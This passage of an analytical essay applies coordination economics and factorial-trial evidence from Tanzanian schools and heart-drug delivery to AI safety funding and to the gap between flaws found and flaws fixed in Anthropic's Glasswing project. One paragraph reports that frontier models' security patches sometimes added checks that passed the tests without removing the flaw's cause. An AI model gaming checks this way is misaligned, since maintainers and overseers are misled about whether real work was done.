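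In a third model, a similar result comes from timing, because investment costs money now and raises incomes later. The fourth model, about a railway, is the closest to safety research. No factory can reach its customers without the railway, and the railway cannot cover its costs without enough factories. Murphy and colleagues conclude that subsidising the railway may help but is not sufficient, because each factory may still need others to open before it can make a profit. If they don't open, the railway becomes a "white elephant". Similarly, a funder could pay for an excellent deception test that goes unused because each developer is waiting for the others to adopt it. One big customer can solve the problem. Murphy and colleagues cite Colombia's coffee boom in the 1880s, when a single industry needed enough transport to pay for the railway.

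### One weak task

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, starts from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. In his model a product requires *n* tasks, and the quality of each task, *q*, is the share of the product's value that is expected to survive it. If we leave out capital, output is

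$$Y = nB\,q_1q_2\cdots q_n,$$

where *B* is the value per task when everything goes right. Kremer assumes that quantity cannot make up for quality, so a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

If output is the product of the quality of each task, halving the quality of two tasks cuts output by 75%. The reward for doing any other task better also falls by 75%, which gives the people doing those tasks less reason to train and lowers output again. Suppose a safety test has three tasks: researchers build it, engineers run it and managers act on the result. If each task has a quality of 0.9, raising the quality of the researchers' work to 1 adds 0.081 to output. If managers act on only a tenth of the results, the same improvement adds 0.009.

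Even strong complementarity like this doesn't always produce a trap. Kremer shows that firms with good workers in most tasks will pay the most for a good worker in the last one, so people of similar skill end up working together. If employers can see skill perfectly, workers invest the right amount in education, because anyone who trains can count on equally skilled colleagues. Workers underinvest when skill is hard to observe, because the value of training then depends on how well everyone else has trained. If this dependence is strong enough, there can again be several equilibria.

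A research funder who knows which developers will act on a bad result can work with those developers and ignore the rest. But most of the developers' published policies set no checkable limit on acceptable risk, so an outside funder has little basis for judging which developers will act.

### What people do in the laboratory

The theory predicts which outcomes are stable but not which one people will reach. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) tested this with students in a minimum-effort game in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991) describes the design in detail in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. In each round, every player in a group of 14 to 16 chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Each then received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the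 group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. After each round, the players learned only the group's lowest effort.

| Player's own effort | Lowest in group is 7 | Lowest in group is 4 | Lowest in group is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Everyone does best if all choose 7, and nobody then has a reason to choose less. But everyone choosing the same level is an equilibrium at all seven levels, since a player who exceeds the group's minimum only wastes effort. The game uses the same function as min(*R*, *A*), with up to 16 people choosing the inputs.

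In the large groups, first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% of the players had reached the lowest effort. The experimenters then removed the cost of effort. Choosing 7, the best choice for the group, now carried no risk for the individual, and 84% chose it immediately, rising to 96% by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% of the players reached the lowest effort within five rounds, even though the students had just succeeded together and evidently understood the game.

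Some of the same students then played in pairs, with the original payoffs. When partners stayed together, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds, but efforts showed no clear trend when partners changed every round. So a small group was not enough, and keeping the same partner seems to have mattered a great deal.

Group size matters partly because a player who chooses high effort relies on everybody else to do the same. If the only choices are efforts 7 and 1, a player who chooses 7 instead of 1 gains 60 cents if everybody else chooses 7 and loses 60 cents if anybody chooses 1. Choosing 7 therefore makes sense only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is at least 50%. That requires 50% confidence in a single partner, but about 95% confidence in each of 14 others who choose independently.

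In a related experiment that Crawford also describes, payoffs depended on the median effort in a group of nine, so one laggard could do little damage. These groups did not collapse, but settled wherever the median fell in the first round, whether that was good or mediocre. A safety standard that works once most developers use it should therefore be less fragile than one that a single holdout can ruin, though it may get stuck at a mediocre level.

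Later experimenters looked for conditions that restore the better outcome. In one experiment, players coordinated more often when failing to coordinate cost them more. In another, one player in a two-player game could send a written signal before acting, which produced a high degree of coordination on the better outcome. Theorists had doubted that such messages would help, since a player who means to play safe may still profit from persuading the other to take the risk. Funders in the two-funder game have no such motive, because a funder who holds back gets 0 whatever the other does. But if adoption does some good by itself, a research funder with no intention of paying would still have a reason to persuade the adoption funder to go ahead.

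### How to change the game

One funder can go first where the other can see it. If the research funder has already spent its 3 units, the adoption funder gets 7 by acting and 0 by not acting, so it acts. The research funder can foresee this and should be willing to start. A company can also move first by publicly committing itself to a safeguard before the safeguard exists. The move has to be hard to reverse, because the other funder can't rely on a promise that can be quietly dropped. Going first also fails if the other funder doesn't think the test is worth 10, and a first mover who sees more than a 70% chance of this should keep its money.

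Neither funder needs to take this risk if both make conditional pledges, each promising to pay 3 if the other does. Each gets 7 if both pledge and 0 otherwise, so neither can lose 3. A pledge is therefore worth making if there is any chance that the other funder will pledge too, rather than only if that chance is above 30%. This resembles the rounds in which effort was free, when making the best choice for the group could not lose anyone money. Both sides must be able to check whether the condition has been met. They might be able to check that the developer has fixed a score at which it will delay a release, but not that it "supports the test".

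An assurance contract extends the idea to many contributors. An organiser collects pledges and takes the money only if they reach a stated target, much as the crowdfunding site Kickstarter does. But a funder still gains nothing by pledging if nobody else does, so nobody pledging remains an equilibrium. The organiser can remove that equilibrium by offering a bonus of, say, 1 unit to everyone who pledged if the target isn't met. Pledging is then better than not pledging whatever the others do, and if everyone pledges, the organiser never pays the bonus.

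The target is harder to choose. If the contract needs ten of twelve developers, each may hope to be one of the two who get the benefit without paying, and a real conflict of interest enters a game that had none. If the contract needs all twelve, nobody can ride free, but one refusal sinks it. (Competition between developers makes this harder still.)

A single funder of both halves spends 6 to gain 10 and doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do, though it can still get trapped if it judges one step at a time. Rosenstein-Rodan took an example from the economist Allyn Young, in which a planned Tube line could not earn enough from fares. Another company bought the land and houses along the route and built the line, because the rise in property values more than covered the shortfall. Young doubted that such gains should count, since property would lose value in the districts people left.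 A funder of both halves of a safety programme should similarly doubt its gains if the programme's new users merely switched from an equally good test.

The two funders can get much of this benefit without merging. The research funder could guarantee to refund the adoption funder's 3 units if the research never appears. The adoption funder could then act safely, and the guarantee would cost the research funder nothing as long as it funds the research.

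Finally, a government can require adoption. If the penalty for holding back is more than 3, the adoption side acts regardless of what it expects, and the research funder can count on 7. In this game, a mandate on one side is enough, and nobody pays the penalty. But the mandate also forces developers to pay for a test when no good one exists, so they lose 3 and avert no harm.

### When the missing half does not exist

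Each of these remedies depends on the two halves actually doing 10 units of good together. Suppose the funders coordinate perfectly but the test might not work. Each should then pay for its half only if the chance of success is above 30%, and a single funder paying for both halves should do so only if the chance is above 60%. At 20%, the single funder would spend 6 to get an expected 2. So when two funders both stay out, an outsider can't tell from their inactivity alone whether they failed to coordinate or were right not to fund the work.

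The economists' evidence for the big push is suggestive at best. One objection is that if trade is free and cheap, a shoe factory can sell abroad and doesn't need other local factories to create its customers. Murphy and colleagues reply with figures from Hollis Chenery and co-workers on fast-growing economies between the early 1950s and the early 1970s. In countries with more than 20 million people, home demand accounted for 72–74% of the growth in industrial output. Even in South Korea, known for its exports, the share was 53% between 1955 and 1973. These figures show that home customers mattered, but not that the factories would have failed if each had started alone, which the theory requires.

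South Korea is also Murphy and colleagues' main example of a country that coordinated its investment. They argue that such a country can industrialise with smaller subsidies than a country that promotes one industry at a time, because the industries in effect subsidise one another. This conclusion comes from their models rather than from a comparison of actual costs, and they urge caution about the policy lessons. They also acknowledge that historians disagree about whether railways were pivotal to industrialisation.

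State planners may be bad at running a big push even where the industries really are complements. Morck (2011), in *Finance and Governance in Developing Economies*, argues that state-led pushes run into well-known government failures. Successful coordination may come instead from a large business group whose controlling shareholder profits from building up many industries together. The group stands to lose its own money if one of them turns out to be unnecessary.

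In the first model from Murphy and colleagues, joint investment could not work because a firm that lost money alone did nothing for the others. In their wage model, it worked because even a losing factory brought the other firms customers. A funder can check for a similar benefit when no developer yet uses a safety test. If a working version would make developers readier to change their logging and release rules, there is some reason to fund both the research and its adoption. If they would still see no use for the result, a larger budget will only produce more unused tests.

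Kremer gives another reason to doubt coordination failure. In a footnote, he calls equilibria in which everyone chooses too little education fragile, because "a small number of people could form a self-enforcing agreement" to do better. This applies especially to two funders, who can talk to each other. Even students who could not talk mostly reached the highest effort when they kept the same partner. If two funders who meet regularly both stay out for years, the more likely explanation is that at least one of them doubts the 10. A test that a dozen developers must adopt together is much more like the large groups, where each player had to be nearly certain of what everyone else would do.

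## A randomized test: school grants and teacher pay in Tanzania

The evidence for the big push remains indirect because researchers can't randomly assign some countries to build their factories one at a time and others to build them all together. They can run that kind of test on schools. In *Inputs, Incentives, and Complementarities in Education*, Mbiti, Muralidharan and colleagues (2019) tested school grants and teacher bonuses, separately and together, in a trial of 350 Tanzanian schools.

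The schools were short of materials and teaching. In a companion paper, *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs*, Mbiti, Romero and Schipper (2019) cite World Bank figures from around that time. About five pupils shared each mathematics textbook. During unannounced visits, almost a quarter of teachers were absent and only half of those at school were in a classroom, so pupils lost nearly 60% of their planned teaching time.

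Twaweza, an East African civil society organisation, ran the programme under the name KiuFunza, "thirst to learn". Its earlier project, Uwezo, tested children on a large scale and told communities how little the children were learning. Twaweza had already found that this did not lead to better learning in schools, according to *Designing and Testing a Scalable Teacher Incentive Programme in Tanzania* (2022), a report from the education research programme RISE.

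### Why the trial needed four groups

The researchers assigned the schools at random. For two years, 70 schools received grants with no conditions attached, 70 received bonuses for teachers in the first three grades, 70 received both, and 140 received neither. A teacher earned a bonus for each pupil who passed a test of basic skills and lost no money for pupils who failed.

The Tanzania trial is a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of two or more treatments. The statistician Ronald Fisher promoted this design in agricultural research in the early twentieth century. According to *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), he argued that testing one ingredient at a time sheds "no light whatever" on how ingredients interact.

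The two-by-two test for complements compares average test scores across four groups of schools, and researchers can't calculate the interaction effect if any group is missing. Without the schools that got both grants and teacher bonuses, the researchers would have had two ordinary trials with a shared control group. Without the grants-only schools, they could have measured how much grants add where teachers earn bonuses, but not whether grants add less where they don't.

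The trial contains an example of the second gap. Pupils took one test that determined the bonuses, and the researchers gave a sample of pupils another test with no money at stake. The bonus test took place in the 140 schools with bonuses and in 40 control schools, but not in the schools that had only grants, so only the researchers' test can show whether grants and bonuses are complements.

### What the schools achieved

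Education researchers usually report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.23 standard deviations moves a pupil from the middle of the group to above about 59% of the original scores.

After two years, grants alone had no effect on scores in the researchers' test. Bonuses alone had small positive effects, most of them too small to distinguish from chance. In schools with both, scores were 0.23 standard deviations higher than in the control schools. The separate effects of grants and bonuses made up only 0.05 of that gain, and the other 0.18, more than three quarters, came from combining them (the interaction effect).

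Suppose a funder had tested grants and bonuses in two separate trials. The grants trial would have shown no effect, and the funder would have dropped grants. The bonus trial would have shown a small, uncertain effect, and the funder might have dropped bonuses too, or kept them for lack of a better option. If someone had then proposed doing both, the funder would have added the two results and predicted a gain of about 0.05. Even though neither trial would have contained a mistake, the actual gain was more than four times as large.

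Averaging can hide the same thing even when all four groups exist. If we treat the effect of grants alone as exactly zero and that of bonuses alone as 0.05, grants add nothing in schools without bonuses and 0.18 in schools with them, an average of 0.09. Reporting that grants raise scores by 0.09 would be wrong for both kinds of school.

Economists often leave interactions out when they analyze factorial experiments. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, looked at 27 factorial experiments published in leading economics journals between 2007 and 2017. The original analyses of nineteen left out interactions, and more than half of the results from those nineteen lost statistical significance once interactions were included.

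### How extra books can produce no extra learning

Surprisingly, the grants achieved nothing even though the schools had so few textbooks. Mbiti and colleagues explain this with a model in which teachers care about how much pupils learn but also find effort burdensome. When nothing rewards results, better materials let teachers reach an acceptable level of learning with less work, so they reduce their effort and pupils learn no more than before.

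To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose that learning equals effort multiplied by materials, and that parents and the head teacher accept any level of learning of at least 6. With 1 unit of materials, the teacher puts in 6 units of effort. If a grant doubles the materials, the teacher can cut effort to 3, and learning stays at 6.

Suppose the teacher now earns a bonus of 7 for each unit of learning, and an effort of *E* costs the teacher *E*²/2. The teacher works harder until the next bit of effort costs as much as it earns, which happens when effort is 7 times the materials.

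| | Effort | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 6 | 6 |
| **Grant only** | 3 | 6 |
| **Bonus only** | 7 | 7 |
| **Both** | 14 | 28 |

The grant makes the teacher work less when there is no bonus and more when there is one, because each hour of teaching now produces more learning and so more pay. A bonus of 5 instead of 7 would also have no effect on its own, since the teacher would already be working harder than the bonus justified. Separate trials of the grant and the bonus would then both show exactly zero effect, while the two programmes together would raise learning from 6 to 20.

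The example also shows how little a zero result may reveal about materials. If the teacher had kept effort at 6, the grant alone would have doubled learning. The materials worked, and the teacher took the benefit as saved effort. (Whether AI developers cut back their own safety work when outsiders supply some of it is a separate question.)

Test scores alone cannot show that this is what happened in Tanzania. Teachers may have worked about as hard in every group, but schools spent the grants on more useful things when bonuses depended on the results. Either explanation would produce complementarity, but the difference matters to a funder looking for an alternative to bonuses. Stricter rules on grant spending would help if the second explanation is right but might do nothing if the first is.

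### How much weight the 0.18 can bear

An interaction effect is harder to measure than a separate effect because its estimate combines the chance errors of four group averages instead of two. With groups of 70, 70, 70 and 140 schools, and scores that vary equally in each, the estimate of the interaction is about one and a half times as uncertain as that of grants alone. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the effect of grants would have required more than twice as many schools.

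Muralidharan and colleagues warn that most experiments are too small to detect interactions reliably, and that those that do find a significant interaction are likely to exaggerate it considerably. In a small experiment, a modest true effect reaches significance only when chance inflates the estimate. Two of the three economists who give this warning also worked on the Tanzanian trial. That trial was large, and the joint effect was significantly greater than the sum of the separate ones, so the evidence that an interaction exists is stronger than the evidence for its exact size. A funder planning around it should allow for a true figure somewhat below 0.18.

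They also point out that researchers who mainly want to know the separate effects can get better estimates by leaving the combined group empty and assigning its schools to the other groups. This is sound statistical advice, but following it in Tanzania would have removed the combined group, whose 70 schools had nearly all the gain.

### What happened next

The government of Tanzania took up the grants first, although they had had no effect on their own. At the start of 2016 it began sending grants directly to school accounts across the country, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Promoting Early Grade Reading & Numeracy in Tanzania* (2020), the public record of a later trial. In 2017 a minister asked Twaweza for a version of the bonus scheme that the government could expand, and the scheme went back for further testing.

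Two more rounds of trials followed the first, and neither assigned grants at random again. The second round, in 2015 and 2016, compared two new bonus designs in 180 of the original schools. One paid teachers according to how their pupils ranked against others who had started at a similar level. The other paid teachers for each skill a pupil mastered, from recognising numbers to multiplication, so they could earn something even for a weak pupil. On the test with no money at stake, the ranking design raised scores by 0.044 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, and the skills design raised them by 0.096, which was statistically significant.

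Twaweza chose the skills design for the third round, from 2019 to 2021, and made it cheaper by testing only 15 pupils per grade in the two lowest grades. RISE reports preliminary gains of 0.16 standard deviations in the second year and 0.18 in the third, again on the test with no money at stake. On the test that determined the bonuses, the gains were more than twice as large, which the researchers attribute to pupils trying harder on the day. The scheme worked better after the first year, an improvement that a one-year pilot would have missed. The researchers think this happened because teachers trusted the offer once they had been paid.

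In the third round, bonuses without the trial's grants achieved most of what the combination had achieved before. This would weaken the case for complementarity if the schools had no other grants, but by then the government was sending grants directly to schools. If that money reached the schools in the trial, the third round measured what bonuses add to schools that already have grants, which was 0.23 in the first trial. The better bonus design would explain the result equally well. Nobody varied the grants in the third round, so the results cannot separate the two explanations.

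The third round crossed bonuses with a new school inspection programme, in 397 schools. Only 50 schools had bonuses without inspection, and 25 had bonuses with the basic version of the programme. Before the trial, the researchers calculated that a difference between such groups in the first two grades would have to be about 0.27 standard deviations for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The trial would probably have missed an interaction as large as the one between grants and bonuses.

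There is little evidence from elsewhere. Mbiti, Romero and Schipper cite an experiment in Uganda in which bonuses based on rankings had no effect on learning, except among the top pupils in schools with textbooks. That fits the idea that incentives work only when schools have materials, but schools with textbooks may differ from other schools in many ways. In China, a similar bonus scheme for mathematics teachers did raise scores.

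### Complements, but in what proportion?

The schools with both programmes also had more money spent on them. Mbiti and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that larger bonuses alone, at the same total cost, would have done as well.

The interaction effect is not enough to determine whether a funder should buy both programmes or spend everything on one. Suppose a grant and a bonus programme each cost 1 unit per school and a funder has 2 units. Buying one of each gains 0.23. The funder could instead double the bonus and give no grant, but no school in the trial received that combination. If the effect of a bonus is proportional to its size, doubling it gains 0.10, and the funder should buy both programmes. But if teachers mostly ignore small bonuses, doubling the bonus might gain 0.25, and the funder should spend everything on bonuses. The interaction effect is 0.18 in both cases,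 because it depends only on the four groups in the trial.

Those four groups show that grants and bonuses of the sizes tested are complements, but they don't show which affordable mix of the two is best. A fifth group of schools, with no grants and the combined program's whole budget paid out in bonuses, would have tested at least the most obvious alternative to combining them.

How much this matters depends on what the funder already pays for. A government that gives every school a grant anyway needs to know only what bonuses would add, which in the trial was 0.23 standard deviations for the price of the bonuses. A new funder with a fixed budget and no programmes has to pay for the grants as well. If the 0.05 estimate for bonuses alone is right, the combination does more good per unit of money than bonuses alone as long as the grants cost less than about 3.6 times as much as the bonuses.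 This comparison applies only to bonuses of the size tested.

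## Discovery outrunning delivery: heart drugs and software flaws

In Tanzania, nobody tested how best to split a fixed budget between grants and bonuses. A similar question is easier to answer in medicine, where doctors can measure both factors in the product model. The good a drug does is roughly its effect on each patient multiplied by the share of patients who get it.

Woolf and Johnson (2005), in *The Break-Even Point*, argued that the United States spent too much on improving drugs and too little on fidelity, their word for getting patients the treatment they need, properly and on time. Drug companies were spending $32 billion a year on new products, and the National Institutes of Health, a public funder of medical research, had a budget of $29 billion. The main federal agency for research on health care delivery had about $300 million.

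### How much better a new drug has to be

Suppose a disease would kill 100,000 people a year without treatment. A drug cuts the death rate by 20%, and 80% of the people who need it take it, so it saves 100,000 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 16,000 lives. If everyone who needs it took it, it would save 20,000. The break-even point for a new drug that still reached only 80% of patients is a 25% cut in the death rate, which would also save 20,000 lives.

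Write *e* for the old drug's reduction in risk, *d* for the share of patients who take it, and *e*′ for the new drug's reduction. If the new drug reaches the same share of patients, it does more good than full delivery of the old one when *e*′*d* > *e*, or

$$e' > \frac{e}{d}.$$

The new drug therefore has to be 1/*d* times as good as the old one, however good the old one was. Woolf and Johnson worked through two examples.

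| | Aspirin after a stroke | Older statins for heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| **Reduction in risk** | 23% | 24% |
| **Share of patients treated** | 58% | 33% |
| **Break-even point** | about 40% | about 72% |
| **A new drug must be** | 1.7 times as good | 3 times as good |
| **Newer drugs were** | 1.10 to 1.12 times as good | 1.12 to 1.26 times as good at lowering cholesterol |

Among 100,000 people who would otherwise have another stroke, giving aspirin to 58% prevents 13,340 strokes, and giving it to everyone would prevent 9,660 more. Drug companies tested two alternatives, clopidogrel and ticlopidine, in trials with 22,976 people. The new drugs were 10–12% better than aspirin at preventing strokes, heart attacks and similar events. If a drug is 12% better but still reaches only 58% of patients, it prevents about 1,600 more strokes than aspirin does now, a sixth of the gain from giving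 aspirin to everyone.

Reaching every patient would be difficult, but the conclusion about aspirin doesn't depend on it. A drug that is 12% better does as much good as a 12% relative rise in the share of patients treated, from 58% to 65%.

The evidence for the statin example is weaker. Nobody yet knew how many deaths the newest statin, rosuvastatin, would prevent, so Woolf and Johnson guessed from how much it lowered cholesterol. For delivery, they relied on a trial in which a red notice on the front of a patient's chart led doctors to start or increase treatment for 94% of patients, compared with 10% without the notice. They calculated that routine reminders would save seven times as many lives as rosuvastatin. This assumes that the 94% from one trial is the share of patients who would take a statin everywhere, and that they would keep taking it.

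Better drugs and better delivery are complements here. The 12% improvement over aspirin prevents 1,600 more strokes at current delivery rates, and would prevent 2,760 more if everyone got the drug. But there is no trap, because each improvement is worth having without the other. If the costs were roughly equal, a single funder who compared what another dollar would achieve in each area would have moved money to delivery.

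### Nobody holds both budgets

No such funder existed, which Woolf and Johnson consider the most important limit of their argument. Drug companies decide what to spend on new drugs, while health systems and government agencies decide what to spend on delivery. AstraZeneca developed rosuvastatin mainly to compete with Pfizer's statin, so it had no reason to spend that money on a campaign that would also have increased Pfizer's sales.

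They also acknowledge that their calculations assume untreated patients face the same risk as treated ones and would benefit as much. They add that the two kinds of work don't really compete, since a pill that is easier to take, or an advertising campaign for a new one, can bring more patients into treatment.

The journal printed two editorials with the article. One agreed that the country spent far too little on putting research into practice, but noted that high-risk patients, who gain most from treatment, may already be the most likely to get it. The remaining patients would then benefit less than average from treatment. A slightly better drug can also be a good buy if it costs little to develop. And delivering a poor treatment to more people does little good. Giving every syphilis patient the arsenic compounds doctors once used would have helped few of them. The older statins themselves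 came out of laboratory research.

In the other editorial, Teutsch (2005) and a co-author warned against assuming that closing the treatment gap would be easier or cheaper than developing new drugs. They noted that half of new patients with chronic conditions stop taking their regular medicines within a year. Both worked for the drug company Merck and held its stock, but later evidence supports them on this point. *Improving health outcomes* (McKee and Chow, 2012) cites a review of trials of programmes to help patients keep taking their medicines. Nearly all the programmes that worked in the long run were complex, and even the best did not improve adherence or health much.

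### Delivery since 2005

American figures on aspirin give no sign of a large improvement. In a 2015 survey, *Aspirin Use among Adults with Cardiovascular Disease in the United States* found that 57% of people who had had a stroke took aspirin at least every other day. (The earlier 58% included other antiplatelet drugs, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable.)

*Closing the Gaps in Care of Dyslipidemia*, a review article, reports that 31.8% of patients with coronary disease in a group of American cardiology practices had no statin prescription on record. The other 68% had one, which is about twice the share that Woolf and Johnson used, though specialists who take part in a register may prescribe statins more often than most doctors. The review also reports that more than half of patients with established disease stopped taking their statin after only six months.

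Delivery can improve greatly, as it did in China. According to *Trends and Risk Factors Associated With Stroke Recurrence in China, 2007-2018*, the share of stroke patients still taking an antiplatelet drug after a year rose from 51.5% in 2007–2008 to 82.2% in 2015–2018, and the share still taking a statin rose from 11% to 74%. At 11%, a new statin would have had to be nine times as good as the old one to do more good than giving the old one to every patient. At 74%, it would have to be only 1.35 times as good, so better delivery strengthens the case for research.

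Braithwaite, Glasziou and Westbrook (2020), in *The three numbers you need to know about healthcare*, estimate that about 60% of care across medicine follows guidelines, and they say this share has stayed the same for three decades. One difficulty is that research keeps changing what the guidelines recommend. Spitz and Metlock, in *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, estimate that the newest American guideline makes 11.2 million more people eligible for statins, an increase of 36%. If doctors were treating 60% of the people who were already eligible and none of the newly eligible, the share of eligible people treated would drop to 44%, even though no patient had lost treatment.

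### What the software ledger counts

Unlike finding a better statin, which is slow and expensive, finding software flaws became fast and cheap in 2026. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing to give outside organisations its model Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could find and fix flaws that attackers could exploit. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers. By late May, it had concluded that security was now limited by how fast people could check, report and repair flaws, rather than by how fast flaws could be found (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

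Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of totals for the open-source work. These are the figures for 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidates** | 37,966 | Every crash or suspected flaw, before anyone checks it |
| **Reviewed** | 6,376 | Examined by one of six outside security firms |
| **Confirmed** | 6,009 | Real bugs, including known ones and ones that maintainers won't fix |
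| **Reported** | 5,087 | Sent to maintainers, 3,225 of them without an outside check |
| **Acknowledged** | 3,635 | The maintainer replied |
| **Patched** | 629 | The maintainer released a fix, which users may not have installed |

The dashboard also links to a ledger with an entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The security company VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in November, and Poireault (2026) reported VulnCheck's count in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, an article for the news site Infosecurity Magazine. Of 7,349 entries, 217 were marked fixed, 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not yet marked fixed, and 193 were waiting to be sent. Another 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419.

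The dashboard's count of 629 and the ledger's count of 217 describe the same work, but the dashboard's is the better measure of repair. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two records and found that the dashboard counts every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer answered the report, while only 217 of these are marked "fixed" in the ledger.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, most of which nobody has checked. It also takes the duplicates as evidence that other people found and fixed the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as an entry for the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the duplicates point to repeated reports, not to flaws that others fixed first. VulnCheck sells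 data on vulnerabilities, as Cornelißen notes, which may explain its sharp tone. It has better reason to doubt the 94.2% of reviewed findings that Anthropic counts as valid, since that rate covers only a sixth of the candidates and includes bugs that maintainers will never fix.

### How long a repair takes, and who does the work

In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. If that average covers only finished repairs, it shows how fast a repair can go but not how long a typical report waits, because it leaves out every flaw still unpatched.

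*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. By November it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches. The share patched doubled, from 6% to 12%, but Anthropic reported about 640 new flaws a month and learned of just under 100 patches, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled to about 4,460. At that rate of patching, fixing them all would take nearly four years, even if no more were reported.

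Some of the delay is just newness. Maintainers normally have 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw, and more than 60% of the ledger's entries appeared after early September. Yet even if all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of that group more than five months later. (Duplicates in the May total, and silent repairs that Anthropic missed, could raise this somewhat.)

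Anthropic relies on the six firms to check its findings before it reports them to maintainers, who do most of the work from then on. Checking has not kept up with discovery. When Anthropic opened a scanning service for open-source projects in October, it had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidate findings, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Projects that join get reports sooner because nobody reviews the reports first. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as one for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

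The maintainers then have to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck's review, 19 of the 34 reports that curl had published were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and nine were still awaiting a verdict. Some other maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down.

Maintainers seem to act on careful reports more often. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search for software flaws that checks every finding and reports it with a reproducible demonstration. By his count, maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The sample is small and Cornelißen has an interest in the result, but it suggests that the share of findings acted on depends partly on their quality, much as patients' use of a drug depends partly on how easy it is to take.

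### The break-even rule applied to flaws

Maintainers have patched 12% of the flaws that Anthropic has reported. By the break-even rule, better discovery would do more good than fixing every flaw already found only if the new finds were about eight times as valuable. Using the ledger's 217 fixes instead of the dashboard's 629 raises the factor to 23. Both factors are reasons to spend on repair, but the rule fits software less well than aspirin.

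One reason is that flaws differ in severity. As of May, maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the roughly 530 reported flaws that Anthropic estimated to be of high or critical severity, and about 2% of the rest. If maintainers fix the worst flaws first, they remove a larger share of the danger than of the flaws. The size of this difference is hard to estimate because the severity ratings are unreliable. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, whereas maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

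VulnCheck adds that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities it credits Anthropic with finding. This may be because most of them were unimportant, or because maintainers fixed some before anyone could attack.

An unfixed flaw can also do harm, whereas an aspirin that nobody takes does none. Suppose each repaired flaw averts a harm *b*, each find that stays unrepaired adds a risk *h*, and *s* is the share repaired. The average find is then worth

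$$sb - (1-s)h.$$

With *s* at 12%, this is positive only if *h* is less than about a seventh of *b*. While a report stays private, *h* is probably small, since attackers could find the flaw without it. But *h* grows when the details become public. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the disclosure deadline for flaws reported from January 2027 falls from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, with a possible 14-day extension. Users will be warned earlier, but unless repair speeds up, more flaws will become public without a patch.

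Finally, the rule assumes that a better drug reaches the same share of patients as the old one. With software flaws, more reports can reduce the number of repairs. Suppose a team has 100 hours and needs one hour to check each report and ten to fix each flaw. With 10 reports, it spends 10 hours checking and can fix nine flaws. With 50 reports, it spends 50 hours checking and can fix only five. Past some point, then, someone who finds flaws does more good by sending fewer and better reports, or by paying somebody to deal with them.

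### Paying for repairs, or automating them

At the launch of Glasswing, Anthropic promised $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security, according to 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026), a Chinese news report. This 25-to-1 ratio exaggerates the imbalance between finding and fixing flaws, because users can also spend the credits on writing patches. Anthropic has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that will help maintainers sort and process reports, and its policy is to send a suggested patch when it has one.

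If AI could write the patches too, the shortage of maintainers would matter much less. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change what the program did. Both models had low success rates, often blocking only some of the exploits or adding checks that passed the tests without removing the cause. Six deliberately hard cases are weak evidence about routine bugs, and models improve quickly, but a maintainer who receives such a patch still has to review it.

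Repairs are much faster when an organisation fixes its own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had released 97 patches for the flaws in Anthropic's reports. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies repairing their own software. The ledger does not include the companies' patches.

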